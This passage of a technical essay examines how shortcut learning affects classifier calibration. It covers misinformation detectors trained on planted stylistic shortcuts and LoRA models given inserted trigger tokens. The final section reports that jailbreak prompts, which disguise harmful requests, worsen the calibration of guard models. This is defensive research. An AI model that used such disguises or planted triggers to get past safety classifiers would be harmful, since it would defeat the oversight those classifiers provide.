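These theorems cover linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of neural network, but Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data and without any penalty on large weights:

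| | After 50 passes | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (L2 norm) | 13.6 | 27.54 |
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on the validation data, but its validation loss more than doubled. If the mistakes account for nearly all of that loss, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13, so the network gave the true label a far smaller probability when it was wrong. Soudry and colleagues write that the increase means only that the model's weights are getting larger, not that the model is getting worse. That is fair if only the predicted labels matter, but the model did get worse for anyone who acts on its confidence.

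Guo and colleagues saw the same split on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting its loss. They explain that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training can reduce the loss only by raising the network's confidence. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

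Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the optimal weights finite. In the single-cue case, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ with $\lambda = 0.001$ stops the log-odds at about 5.25, a confidence of 0.995. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they stop at about 3.36, a confidence of 0.966. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will probably choose too little. Stopping training early also limits how large the log-odds grow.

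Training with cross-entropy tends to increase a network's scores, but how much they grow depends on the architecture and the training procedure. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less under distribution shift than that of earlier models. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference.

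### Shortcuts and perfect genuine cues

In the two-cue detector, even an ideal learner would use the shortcut, because tone is right more often than the encyclopedia check in the training data. It is harder to see why a classifier would rely on a shortcut when a genuine cue is always right, but *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even in a linear model.

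One experiment used 1,000 synthetic training examples with 300 features each. One feature, the genuine cue, was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the genuine cue. The other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used the genuine cue would score 100% on both sets. After 50,000 passes through the data, the trained model classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy was still below 40%, worse than guessing.

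Gradient descent moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a sufficient score. The shortcut is ten times as large as the genuine cue, so a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the score as a weight of 1 on the cue. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but with 298 noise features each of those examples has an almost unique pattern, which the model can memorise to correct the error. The shortcut and the memorised noise together need smaller weights than the genuine cue would, so gradient descent favours them.

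Memorised noise does not help the model classify new examples. The model scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that max-margin solutions depend more on the shortcut than on the genuine cue when the shortcut is wrong for less than a tenth of the training examples, its scale is large enough, and there are enough noise features relative to the number of exceptions. The result does not require more features than examples.

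This example also shows how scores can keep growing even when a shortcut has exceptions. In the two-cue detector, the 1% of misaligned posts kept the weight of tone at 4.595. A large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand posts can memorise those exceptions through incidental details, such as an unusual name, which makes the training data separable and lets the scores keep growing. In the linear experiment, the final training loss was around $10^{-9}$, or log-odds of about 20 for the true label. The same large weights apply to new examples, so many of the model's mistakes on the test data should be extremely confident.

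*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives another reason why classifiers favor the shortcut over the genuine cue. They use the shortcut to fit the aligned examples confidently, and those examples then provide little gradient for learning anything else. With two labels, an example's influence on the scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability of its true label. This is 0.5 at the start of training, when the classifier gives both labels equal probability, but 0.01 once the shortcut has raised the true label's probability to 0.99. Puli and colleagues do not think this fully explains the problem, because one theoretical account of it relies on an assumption that fails in their linear example. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that learning one cue early will suppress another that would have been learned later.

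If training causes part of the problem by pushing scores ever higher, a loss that discourages very large scores should reduce reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. They measured accuracy on the combination of label and group where it was lowest. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 60.1%, and the four alternatives reached between 67.8% and 69.9%. When every method was tuned without group information, cross-entropy reached 60.7% and the alternatives between 65.6% and 67.8%. These results support their explanation for real text, though accuracy in the worst group was still well below what a moderator would want.

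Some tasks are also more likely than others to have a genuine cue that perfectly predicts the label. Hair colour in a photograph determines whether the label "blond" is right, but the text of a post often does not determine whether its claim is true, because checking it requires outside knowledge. Misinformation detectors are therefore usually closer to the two-cue case, where using the shortcut lowers the training loss even for an ideal learner.

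### Why validation data give no warning

Developers normally choose between detectors using validation data, which, like ordinary test data, share the shortcut. If tone matches the label in 99% of validation posts, the two-cue detector has an accuracy of 99%, while the detector with only the genuine cue has an accuracy of 80%. Both have an ECE of 0, so developers would choose the two-cue detector for its higher accuracy, even though it will fail completely when tone reverses. The validation sets of Wan and colleagues also share the training shortcut.

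Inflated scores are almost as hard to notice. If training doubled all the scores of the two-cue detector, its mean confidence on validation data would be 0.9997 and its accuracy would still be 0.99, a signed gap of only 0.01. On fully reversed posts, the same detector would have a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.

A rising validation loss is often a sign that confidence has outgrown accuracy, but it appears only when the classifier gets some validation examples wrong. Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows like $\log t$ if the max-margin solution misclassifies at least one validation example. If the shortcut alone determines that solution and matches the label in every validation text, the solution misclassifies none of them. The validation loss then falls along with the training loss, so early stopping based on validation loss does not end training.

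Validation data are more informative when they include misaligned texts and the genuine cue is very accurate. In the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut model's accuracies of 90% and 30% on the two groups would give it about 84% on validation data with the same correlation as the training data. A model that used the genuine cue would score 100%, so selecting by plain validation accuracy would yield the right model. In the two-cue case, this method yields the wrong model because the genuine cue is right only 80% of the time.

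Calibrating on the validation data does not avoid the problem. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and a spurious-correlation attack breaks that assumption.

### When confidence would fall instead

The result in the two-cue example occurs only when the shortcut is strong, the detector relies on it, and the reversal is large. The table below shows how much the result depends on the strength of the shortcut. The genuine cue is still right 80% of the time, and after the reversal tone is wrong for every post. Mean confidence before the reversal equals accuracy because all these detectors are calibrated on their training distribution.

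| Tone matches label in training | Confidence, cues agree | Confidence, cues disagree | Mean confidence before reversal | Mean confidence after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.987 | 0.826 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0% |

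The detector that uses only the genuine cue has a confidence of 0.80 on every post. A detector trained on the shortcut has a higher mean confidence on reversed posts only if tone matched the label in more than about 92.5% of training posts. If tone matched the label in 90% of them, accuracy on reversed posts still falls to 0%, but mean confidence is below 0.80.

Confidence falls furthest when the cues have equal weight. In the 80% row, the detector gives a confidence of 0.5 whenever the two cues disagree, and a full reversal makes them disagree for 80% of posts. The 40% accuracy in that row is based on breaking these ties at random. A moderator would at least notice the problem, because most posts would have a confidence of 0.5.

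The 60% shortcut is too weak to change any of the detector's predictions, so accuracy stays at 80% even when the shortcut reverses completely. Mean confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.39 because the two cues now agree only when the encyclopedia check is wrong. The detector's confidence is therefore 0.857 on the posts it gets wrong and 0.727 on the posts it gets right.

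In one case Wan and colleagues tested, the planted shortcut was weak. They asked a language model to rewrite posts as if by a young or an elderly author, or by a man or a woman. Human experts who tried to identify the intended trait agreed with it only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.035, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For sentiment, tone and word choice, the kappa was 0.902. The author traits did little harm to the detectors, as one would expect if the rewritten texts hardly contained them.

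Whether a classifier relies on a shortcut depends on both its training and the test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. One of the tests was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which looking only for shared words leads to wrong answers. For example, "The lawyer advised the doctor" uses the same words as "The doctor advised the lawyer" but does not follow from it. The four of these models with at least 4 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.030 and 0.087. An ordinary generative model had an error of 0.144 when Delaunay read its confidence from the probability of a single output token, and 0.378 when the model wrote its answer in a structured format.

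Nobody had planted the word-overlap shortcut in these models' training data, and the low errors are consistent with the models relying on it very little. The evidence comes from a single audit with 300 sentence pairs, too few to say much about the difference between 0.030 and 0.087. It does show that a classifier is not necessarily badly calibrated on a test set designed to expose a shortcut.

The size of the reversal matters mostly for accuracy. Let $s$ be the share of test posts in which tone matches the label. For the detector trained with the 99% shortcut, accuracy equals $s$, and mean confidence works out as

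$$0.968 + 0.022\,s$$

If the match $s$ falls from 99% to 90%, accuracy is 90% and mean confidence is 0.988. The detector is overconfident by about nine percentage points, but it is still more accurate than one that uses only the genuine cue, unless $s$ drops below 80%. If tone stops carrying information ($s$ = 50%), accuracy is 50% and confidence is 0.98, a signed gap of 0.48. This is still a serious failure, and probably a more realistic one on a platform than a complete reversal.

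Text that is unfamiliar in every respect can instead lower a classifier's confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews classified with DistilBERT, a small language model, and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards the best constant answer, which for a classifier is the share of each label in the training data. When two labels are equally common, this answer gives each a probability of 0.5, the lowest possible confidence.

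Kang and colleagues traced this tendency to the size of the signal inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the later layers less well, so their internal representations shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms, which approximate the label shares. Adversarial inputs, which are altered specifically to fool the network, are one exception.

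A reversed post is familiar in this sense because the detector's training data contained many calm posts and many false claims about medicine, and only the combination is rare. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, with a score of 0.5 meaning that it cannot tell them apart. On a spurious-correlation attack, such a classifier would probably score close to 0.5, because the shares of calm posts and of fake posts are the same in both sets. The internal signal from tone should then be as strong as it was in training, so the detector's output should not fall back towards 0.5. An attacker would be more likely to lower the detector's confidence by disguising false posts in a style absent from its training data than by copying the tone of genuine news.

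## Misinformation detectors trained on planted shortcuts

Wan and colleagues published their experiments on planted shortcuts in June 2025. A later version, with the same main claims in its abstract, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The paper reports mostly accuracies, but many are low enough to set a minimum for the calibration error.

### Datasets and detectors

The experiments use 16 datasets, 14 of which are existing collections of rumours, fake news and disinformation. The texts in Twitter16, a set of rumours from Twitter, average 13 words, while the articles in Politifact average almost 1,100. Wan and colleagues took at most 1,000 texts from each dataset and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the largest training sets contain only about 600 texts and the largest test sets about 200.

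The other two datasets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, test whether detectors can recognise a false fact when the style does not reveal it. The researchers started from questions with known answers, had a language model invent a plausible wrong answer to each, and used grammar rules to turn both answers into statements. One of the true statements is "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972", and a false version would give a different date.

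Five of the seven detectors learn from the training texts. Two use BERT and DeBERTa, pretrained language models that convert a text into a list of numbers. Wan and colleagues kept these models frozen and trained only a small neural network to predict a label from the numbers. The other three, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, were designed to depend less on irrelevant cues. CMTR works with summaries of the text, DISC treats a text as a graph and is meant to separate its causal parts from its incidental ones, and CATCH applies a similar idea to hate speech on different platforms.

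The other two detectors are the language models Mistral and Llama 3. They work zero-shot, meaning they judge each claim true or false without training on the datasets.

### How the rewriting worked

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rewrote each text into versions that differed in one factor. Three factors are explicit: sentiment (positive or negative), tone (formal or informal) and word choice (simple or complex). Two are implicit, the supposed author's age and gender. The paper also has a "vanilla" condition, in which the versions differ only in the type of rewriting, which is either a plain paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing, or an expansion into a news story.

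Wan and colleagues completely reversed the pairing of factor and label. They ran each experiment in both directions, for example once with negative fake texts in training and once with positive ones, and averaged the results. Using both directions matters because some datasets already lean one way. In AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 239 fake tweets but only 56 real ones are negative, so one direction would probably be easier to learn. They also rewrote both real and fake texts so that traces of machine writing would not reveal the label.

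The rewriting had to change the chosen factor without changing whether the text was true. To check that the factor had changed, three annotators compared two rewrites of the same text and chose, for example, the one with the more complex words. Their choices matched the intended answers with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for tone and 0.99 for word choice. For sentiment, Wan and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which labeled many more texts with the intended sentiment after rewriting.

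The annotators could hardly detect the author traits. Llama 3 also often refused to rewrite misinformation in a particular author's voice. If those refusals stayed in the data, they would have given the detectors a cue for "fake" that worked equally well in training and testing, which would have kept accuracy up.

To check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, the annotators judged whether two texts described the same fact. They saw 100 pairs of an original and its rewrite, and 100 pairs of randomly chosen texts. On average, they judged 91.2% of the pairs correctly. This probably overstates the share of rewrites that kept their meaning, because the random pairs were probably easy to recognise as unrelated. If the annotators got all the random pairs right, they judged about 18 of the 100 rewrites to describe a different fact from the original.

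Some of these 18 probably come from the vanilla condition. Wan and colleagues write that the news stories add many fabricated details. In one example, one sentence about hostages in a Sydney café becomes a report with a time of day, eyewitnesses and a gunman. But changed meanings cannot explain the main result. Even if, in the worst case, 18% of the rewrites had switched from true to false or the reverse, a detector that judged truth perfectly would still get about 82% of the labels right.

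Wan and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on the rewritten texts without reversing any correlation, and accuracy changed only slightly. This is limited evidence that the rewriting preserved the facts, because a detector that relies on a post's topic would keep its accuracy even if the facts had changed.

### Accuracy after the reversal

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Wan and colleagues report for each detector across the 16 datasets. The first column of figures shows accuracy when the detectors are trained and tested on the original texts.

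| Detector | Original texts | Vanilla | Sentiment | Tone | Word choice | Author's age | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| BERT | 78.1 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| DeBERTa | 80.2 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| CMTR | 76.9 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
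| DISC | 78.4 | 14.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| CATCH | 78.2 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 73.1 | 74.6 |

The trained detectors fall from 77–80% to 6–19% under the explicit factors, which is much worse than guessing. They lose only a few points under the author traits.

The methods meant to resist irrelevant cues helped very little. CATCH stayed between 15% and 17% under the explicit factors, somewhat better than most of the others, but DISC did about as badly as BERT. Wan and colleagues conclude that changing the model alone is not enough, which seems fair for these three methods.

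DeBERTa averaged 19.2% with the sentiment shortcut, but its scores varied widely between datasets. It scored 74.2% and 58.0% on two collections of news articles from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, 42.0% on Politifact, and at most 20% on each of the other 13. Its accuracy on the original versions of both Kaggle datasets is 99%, so those articles must contain another cue that is nearly always right. That cue could partly counteract the planted one.

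Detectors can rely on cues other than whether an article is true. On NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, where a detector has to know the facts, BERT scored only 58.5% and 54.5% on the original texts, and DeBERTa 66.0% and 61.5%. Much of these detectors' normal performance on the other datasets probably also comes from wording and topic.

Mistral and Llama 3 stayed between 52% and 57% in every condition. This result doesn't really support Wan and colleagues' interpretation that language models rely less on superficial correlations and capture deeper meaning. Neither model trained on the rewritten texts, so neither could learn the planted correlation or be misled when it was reversed. They also had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3 started 8.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and rewriting for sentiment removed 6.2 of those points.

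### What the trained detectors had learned

If every fake text in the training data is negative in sentiment and every real text is positive, a detector can separate them equally well by veracity or by sentiment, and nothing in the data indicates which it should learn. A person who had only those texts and couldn't check the facts might well choose sentiment too. The experiment therefore mostly tests which rule is easier for a detector to find.

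Wan and colleagues tested DeBERTa detectors trained on the sentiment rewrites as sentiment classifiers, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each of two labelled collections. The detectors were given no sentiment labels in training, but they classified sentiment up to 26.7% more accurately than before it. This is the paper's best evidence that a specific shortcut caused the collapse, because a general loss of accuracy would not make a misinformation detector better at recognising sentiment.

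Freezing the language models may have contributed to this. BERT and DeBERTa were pretrained on large amounts of text, so their embeddings already contain a lot of information about sentiment and word choice, which the small network on top can easily learn to use. But training that network can't change BERT or DeBERTa to represent something they don't already represent well, such as whether a date is correct. The experiments don't show whether a detector with all its weights trained would learn the shortcut less readily or exploit it even more thoroughly.

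Wan and colleagues also followed DeBERTa's training on AntiVax, averaging over five runs. Accuracy on the reversed test tweets got worse as training continued.

Another experiment on AntiVax kept the test set fixed and increased the share of training and validation tweets that had the same pairing as the test tweets. DeBERTa's accuracy rose sharply with this share, and for every factor except the author traits, it approached 100% when almost all the training tweets had the test pairing. DeBERTa scores 93% on the original tweets, so it was using the planted cue to avoid mistakes it would normally make.

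This experiment is closer to real conditions than the complete reversal, because some training texts usually contradict a shortcut. The arithmetic of the two-cue detector gives a rough prediction. Suppose the other cues in AntiVax are together right 93% of the time and are independent of the planted cue given the label. If 10% of the training tweets have the test pairing, the planted cue is right for 90% of them, so an ideal learner gives it less weight than the other cues combined. Accuracy on fully reversed tweets would then remain at 93%.

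Calibration would still be poor, but for a different reason. The planted cue would contradict the other cues on 93% of the test tweets, and the detector would classify all of these correctly but with a confidence of only 0.60. It would misclassify the remaining 7% with a confidence of 0.99. The ECE would be about 0.44, mostly from underconfidence. A real detector trained on 600 tweets wouldn't follow this calculation exactly, but the example shows that even a modest number of exceptions can change the kind of calibration error a shortcut causes.

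### The calibration test

To measure calibration, Wan and colleagues sorted predictions into ten confidence bins and calculated ECE. For the trained detectors, confidence is the larger of the two softmax probabilities, so only the upper five bins can contain predictions. For Mistral and Llama 3, confidence is the probability of the word the model gave as its answer, "true" or "false".

Wan and colleagues present calibration plots for the explicit factors and give the ECE values only inside the plots. They report that calibration got much worse for most detectors but stayed fairly stable for the two language models, and that confidence increased even as predictions deteriorated.

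The accuracies alone confirm that the trained detectors were badly calibrated. With two labels, ECE is at least 0.5 minus accuracy, and this bound also holds for averages over several datasets because it holds for each one. DeBERTa's accuracy of 6.4% under word choice therefore implies a mean ECE of at least 0.436. Its accuracy of 19.2% under sentiment, the highest of any trained detector under an explicit factor, implies a mean ECE of at least 0.308.

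These minimum values assume the detector gives every text a confidence of 0.5. If DeBERTa's mean confidence under word choice was at least 0.802, its accuracy on the original texts, its ECE was at least 0.738.

The finding that confidence increased depends on the plots, because an accuracy of 6.4% is compatible with any mean confidence from 0.5 to 1. The increase is plausible, since the planted cue was present in every training text and the weight decay was only 0.00001. With a penalty that small, a classifier with a single cue that is always right can reach log-odds of about 9.3, a confidence of 0.9999.

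The language models' calibration was stable, but a stable ECE can still be high. Mistral's accuracy was between 51.9% and 54.5% in all conditions, so if its mean confidence had been 0.9, its ECE would have been above 0.35 both before and after the rewriting. Stability was also likely from the start, since these models had not learned the correlation that was reversed. This result is therefore not a good reason to choose a zero-shot language model as a detector.

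Wan and colleagues ran each trained detector five times and reported the best performance. This slightly overstates the accuracy of a typical run on both the original and the reversed texts, but the difference matters little when accuracy falls by 60 or 70 points.

### Shortcuts already present in the datasets

Choosing the best of five runs is a bigger problem in the experiments on naturally occurring shortcuts. In these, Wan and colleagues left the texts unchanged and split each dataset by a factor already present in them: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic, or perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. As a control, they trained a detector on a random selection of the same size and tested it on the same texts.

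Accuracy fell sharply in many cases. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% with random training texts to 31.0% when sentiment was paired with the label. On Gossipcop, a collection of celebrity news, it fell from 79.1% to 25.6% when perplexity was paired with the label.

The selection leaves very few test texts, between 2 and 92 per comparison, with 29 for Pheme and 43 for Gossipcop. For COCO, a set of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, DeBERTa's accuracy under the style shortcut rises from 50% to 100%, which Wan and colleagues report as a 100% improvement. That test set has only two texts, so the improvement is one more correct answer. They acknowledge that some of these results may be due to chance and say they ran the experiments five times for this reason. But they report the best run, which does not remove the influence of chance. With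 two test texts, even a detector that guesses is quite likely to get a perfect score in at least one of five runs.

Control accuracy is also suspiciously high on some of the larger test sets. On Streaming-Misinfo, reversing the pairing of style and label reduced DeBERTa's accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1%, apparently one of the clearest results, but DeBERTa normally scores only 61.5% on this dataset.

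The likely explanation is that the selection also changed the proportions of fake and real texts. The dataset contains 440 fake and 434 real statements in a neutral style, but only 60 fake and 66 real ones in a subjective style. Training on neutral fake statements and subjective real ones would make about 87% of the training texts fake. Testing on subjective fake statements and neutral real ones would make about 88% of the test texts real. If the actual proportions were close to these, a detector that labelled everything as fake would score about 12% without using style. A control that happened to label nearly everything as real would score close to 88%, and the best of five runs could do somewhat better.

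The rewriting experiments avoid this problem because each text exists in both versions, so changing the pairing does not change the number of fake texts. They are therefore much better evidence that detectors learn shortcuts, although the shortcuts are artificial. The experiments on existing datasets suggest that natural shortcuts can also do harm, but their individual percentages deserve little weight.

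### Rewriting as a remedy

Wan and colleagues propose using a language model to try to remove shortcuts by rewriting every text before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. They test three versions of this Shortcut Mitigation Framework. The first paraphrases the text, the second summarises its factual content, and the third rewrites it with neutral sentiment. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy in percent, again averaged over the 16 datasets.

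| Planted factor | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

The largest relative improvement the paper reports is 838.4%, for DISC with word choice as the shortcut, where paraphrasing raised accuracy from 6.8% to 63.9%. The percentage is so large because the starting accuracy was so low. Many of the improved accuracies were still below 50%. DeBERTa's best accuracy under an explicit factor was 56.9%, compared with 80.2% on the original texts. The highest accuracy any detector reached with a single remedy under an explicit factor was 67.7%, by CATCH with paraphrased texts and word choice as the shortcut.

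An accuracy below 50% on reversed texts means that the detector still follows the shortcut more often than not. One of the paper's examples shows how a sentiment cue can survive summarization. A positive and a negative post describe the same young men cleaning up after a riot. The summary of the positive post says they are involved in restoring order, while the summary of the negative one says they are forced to clean up and mentions destruction and chaos. The summaries drop much of the emotional wording, but a detector could still tell them apart by sentiment.

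Summaries may also lose details that a detector needs, even if they remove the shortcut as well as paraphrases do. On a measure of text similarity, summarising brought the simple and complex versions of a text closer together than paraphrasing did (0.776 against 0.750), but DeBERTa was 23 points more accurate with paraphrases.

In a test with DeBERTa on AntiVax, rewriting the tweets neutrally and then summarising them worked better than either remedy alone. With sentiment as the planted factor, accuracy was 44.8% with neutral rewriting, 58.0% with summaries and 69.2% with both. The best result for any factor was 79.0%, for tone, still well below the 93% that DeBERTa achieved on the original tweets.

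The remedy can also reduce accuracy when there is little to remove. Under the author traits, it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may sometimes change whether a text is true. This would be a serious drawback for a detector meant to judge truth, and a platform would have to accept that risk on every post, including the many that contain no planted shortcut.

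Wan and colleagues measured the remedy's accuracy and how far it removed the planted factor, but not its effect on ECE. Higher accuracy lowers the minimum possible ECE, which falls from 0.308 to 0.046 for DeBERTa under sentiment when the detector works with summaries. The actual ECE could still be much higher. If the detector's mean confidence on the summaries were 0.9, its signed gap would be 0.446, and a moderator still could not trust its scores.

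### A single token in a fine-tuned language model

The zero-shot language models avoided the planted shortcuts because they had not trained on data containing them. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that do train on such data. The models were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices that add to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. The five models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and the largest was a version of Llama 3.

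Their shortcut is much simpler than a tone or sentiment. They inserted tokens (words or parts of words) into the training texts of only one class. The tokens were dates, country names or pieces of web-page code. The datasets cover film reviews, financial texts, common-sense questions and short biographies, so the study tests text classifiers in general but no misinformation detectors.

In one experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted a single date at a random position in every training text of one class. At test time, they inserted a date into all 25,000 texts, whatever their true class. A model trained without the planted dates had assigned 14,003 texts to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. The model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 texts (98.7%) to class 0, and the one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 (98.0%) to class 1.

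Unlike the reversal that Wan and colleagues used, this test adds the token to every text, so the shortcut is right for one class and wrong for the other. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy is about 50%, which does not by itself imply a high ECE. The experiment measures control over the predicted label, and a model could in principle give these labels with a confidence barely above 0.5, which would keep its ECE near zero. At a confidence of 0.95, its ECE would be about 0.45.

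The effect of the rank depended on how many tokens Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted. With a single token in half of the training texts, a higher rank widened the gap between accuracy on test texts with a matching token and accuracy on clean texts. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed this. When the inserted tokens amounted to 10% of the length of each affected text, a higher rank generally narrowed the gap. Mateos Salles and colleagues think the larger matrices let a model attend to more meaningful features in this case. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem.

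They suggest looking for planted tokens by measuring attention entropy, or how widely a model spreads its attention over a text. Entropy falls when the model concentrates on an inserted token, and they treat a consistent drop below 95% of the normal value as a warning sign. To find the normal value, a developer needs a comparable model trained on clean data.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried to remove the tokens with grammar checkers and with paraphrases by several language models, but none of these methods reliably cleaned the data. A paraphrasing model can keep an inserted date or country as if it were part of the original message. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, paraphrasing was the most effective remedy against shortcuts based on simple or complex word choice, because the language model replaced the words that carried the shortcut. It is much less suitable for shortcuts that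 look like facts, since a good paraphrase should keep the facts.

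## Manipulating the input but not the training data

Planting a shortcut requires control over the training data, which few attackers have. Changing the text that a trained detector reads is much easier, because anyone with an account can post. If other detectors behave like the two-cue detector, this attack should greatly reduce their accuracy but only slightly lower their confidence, as long as they aren't retrained.

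Four studies changed only the input. They test this prediction indirectly, because none reversed a known shortcut and two did not use moderation detectors. ECE is given below in percent, so 6.75% is 0.0675 on the scale used so far.

### Altered comments

Some detectors read the comments under a post as well as the post, since readers of a false story often point out what is wrong with it. In *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on ten datasets of fake news, hate speech, rumours and sarcasm, then tested them with the comments altered in 13 ways. Some changes removed or repeated existing comments, and others used a language model to reword them or write new ones. The posts stayed the same, so the changes could not alter the correct label.

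Three of the detectors in the table, dEFEND, HYPHEN and GET, were designed to combine a text with outside evidence. The other two use BERT and DeBERTa to turn the post and its comments into numbers. The last column averages over the 13 changes and the ten datasets, and 100% means no loss of accuracy.

| Detector | ECE, original comments | ECE, altered comments | Change in points | Relative change | Share of accuracy kept |
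|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 9.44% | 10.90% | +1.46 | +15.5% | 90.9% |
| HYPHEN | 8.74% | 8.89% | +0.15 | +1.7% | 95.1% |
| GET | 11.13% | 10.99% | −0.14 | −1.3% | 97.9% |
| BERT | 6.75% | 8.21% | +1.46 | +21.6% | 92.4% |
| DeBERTa | 5.44% | 5.64% | +0.20 | +3.7% | 92.4% |

The paper's abstract states that polluted evidence increases ECE by up to 21.6%. That figure matches the relative increase for BERT, whose ECE rises by only 1.46 percentage points. The changes for HYPHEN, GET and DeBERTa are too small to mean much. Altered comments hurt the detectors mainly by making them less accurate.

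Wan and colleagues do not report mean confidence, but the figures for DeBERTa suggest how it changed. The model's average accuracy fell by about six points, from 81.7% to roughly 75.5%, while its ECE barely moved. ECE is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If the ECE values average over the datasets in the same way as the accuracies, DeBERTa's mean confidence must have fallen too, unless the model was underconfident before the change and overconfident after it.

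The damage is small compared with that of a planted shortcut, and the study's design explains much of the difference. The detectors used comments as one cue among several, and had learned how much to rely on them from data in which some comments were misleading. The changes to the comments also followed the same instructions for true and false posts, so the new comments didn't consistently point to the wrong label.

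Even so, the detectors relied on comments more than they benefited from them. BERT averaged 83.1% accuracy with comments and 82.6% when trained without them. Tampering with the comments lowered its accuracy by about six points, so a platform that dropped them would lose half a point but remove that risk. Of the remedies Wan and colleagues tried, further training on a few corrected examples worked best, but they measured its effect on accuracy and F1, not on ECE.

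### Guard models and disguised prompts

Liu and colleagues studied nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six of the models classify both user prompts and a language model's answers, and three classify only answers. A guard model's confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to its two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled to add up to 1.

These models were poorly calibrated even without an attack. Average ECE across seven sets of ordinary prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama-Guard, and average ECE on answers ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%.

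Liu and colleagues then tested the guard models on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety rules. These prompts came from HarmBench, a collection for testing such attacks, as did the plain harmful requests they had tested earlier. The two sets do not contain the same requests, so the difference in ECE only approximates the effect of the disguise.

| Guard model | ECE, plain harmful prompts | ECE, disguised prompts |
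|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
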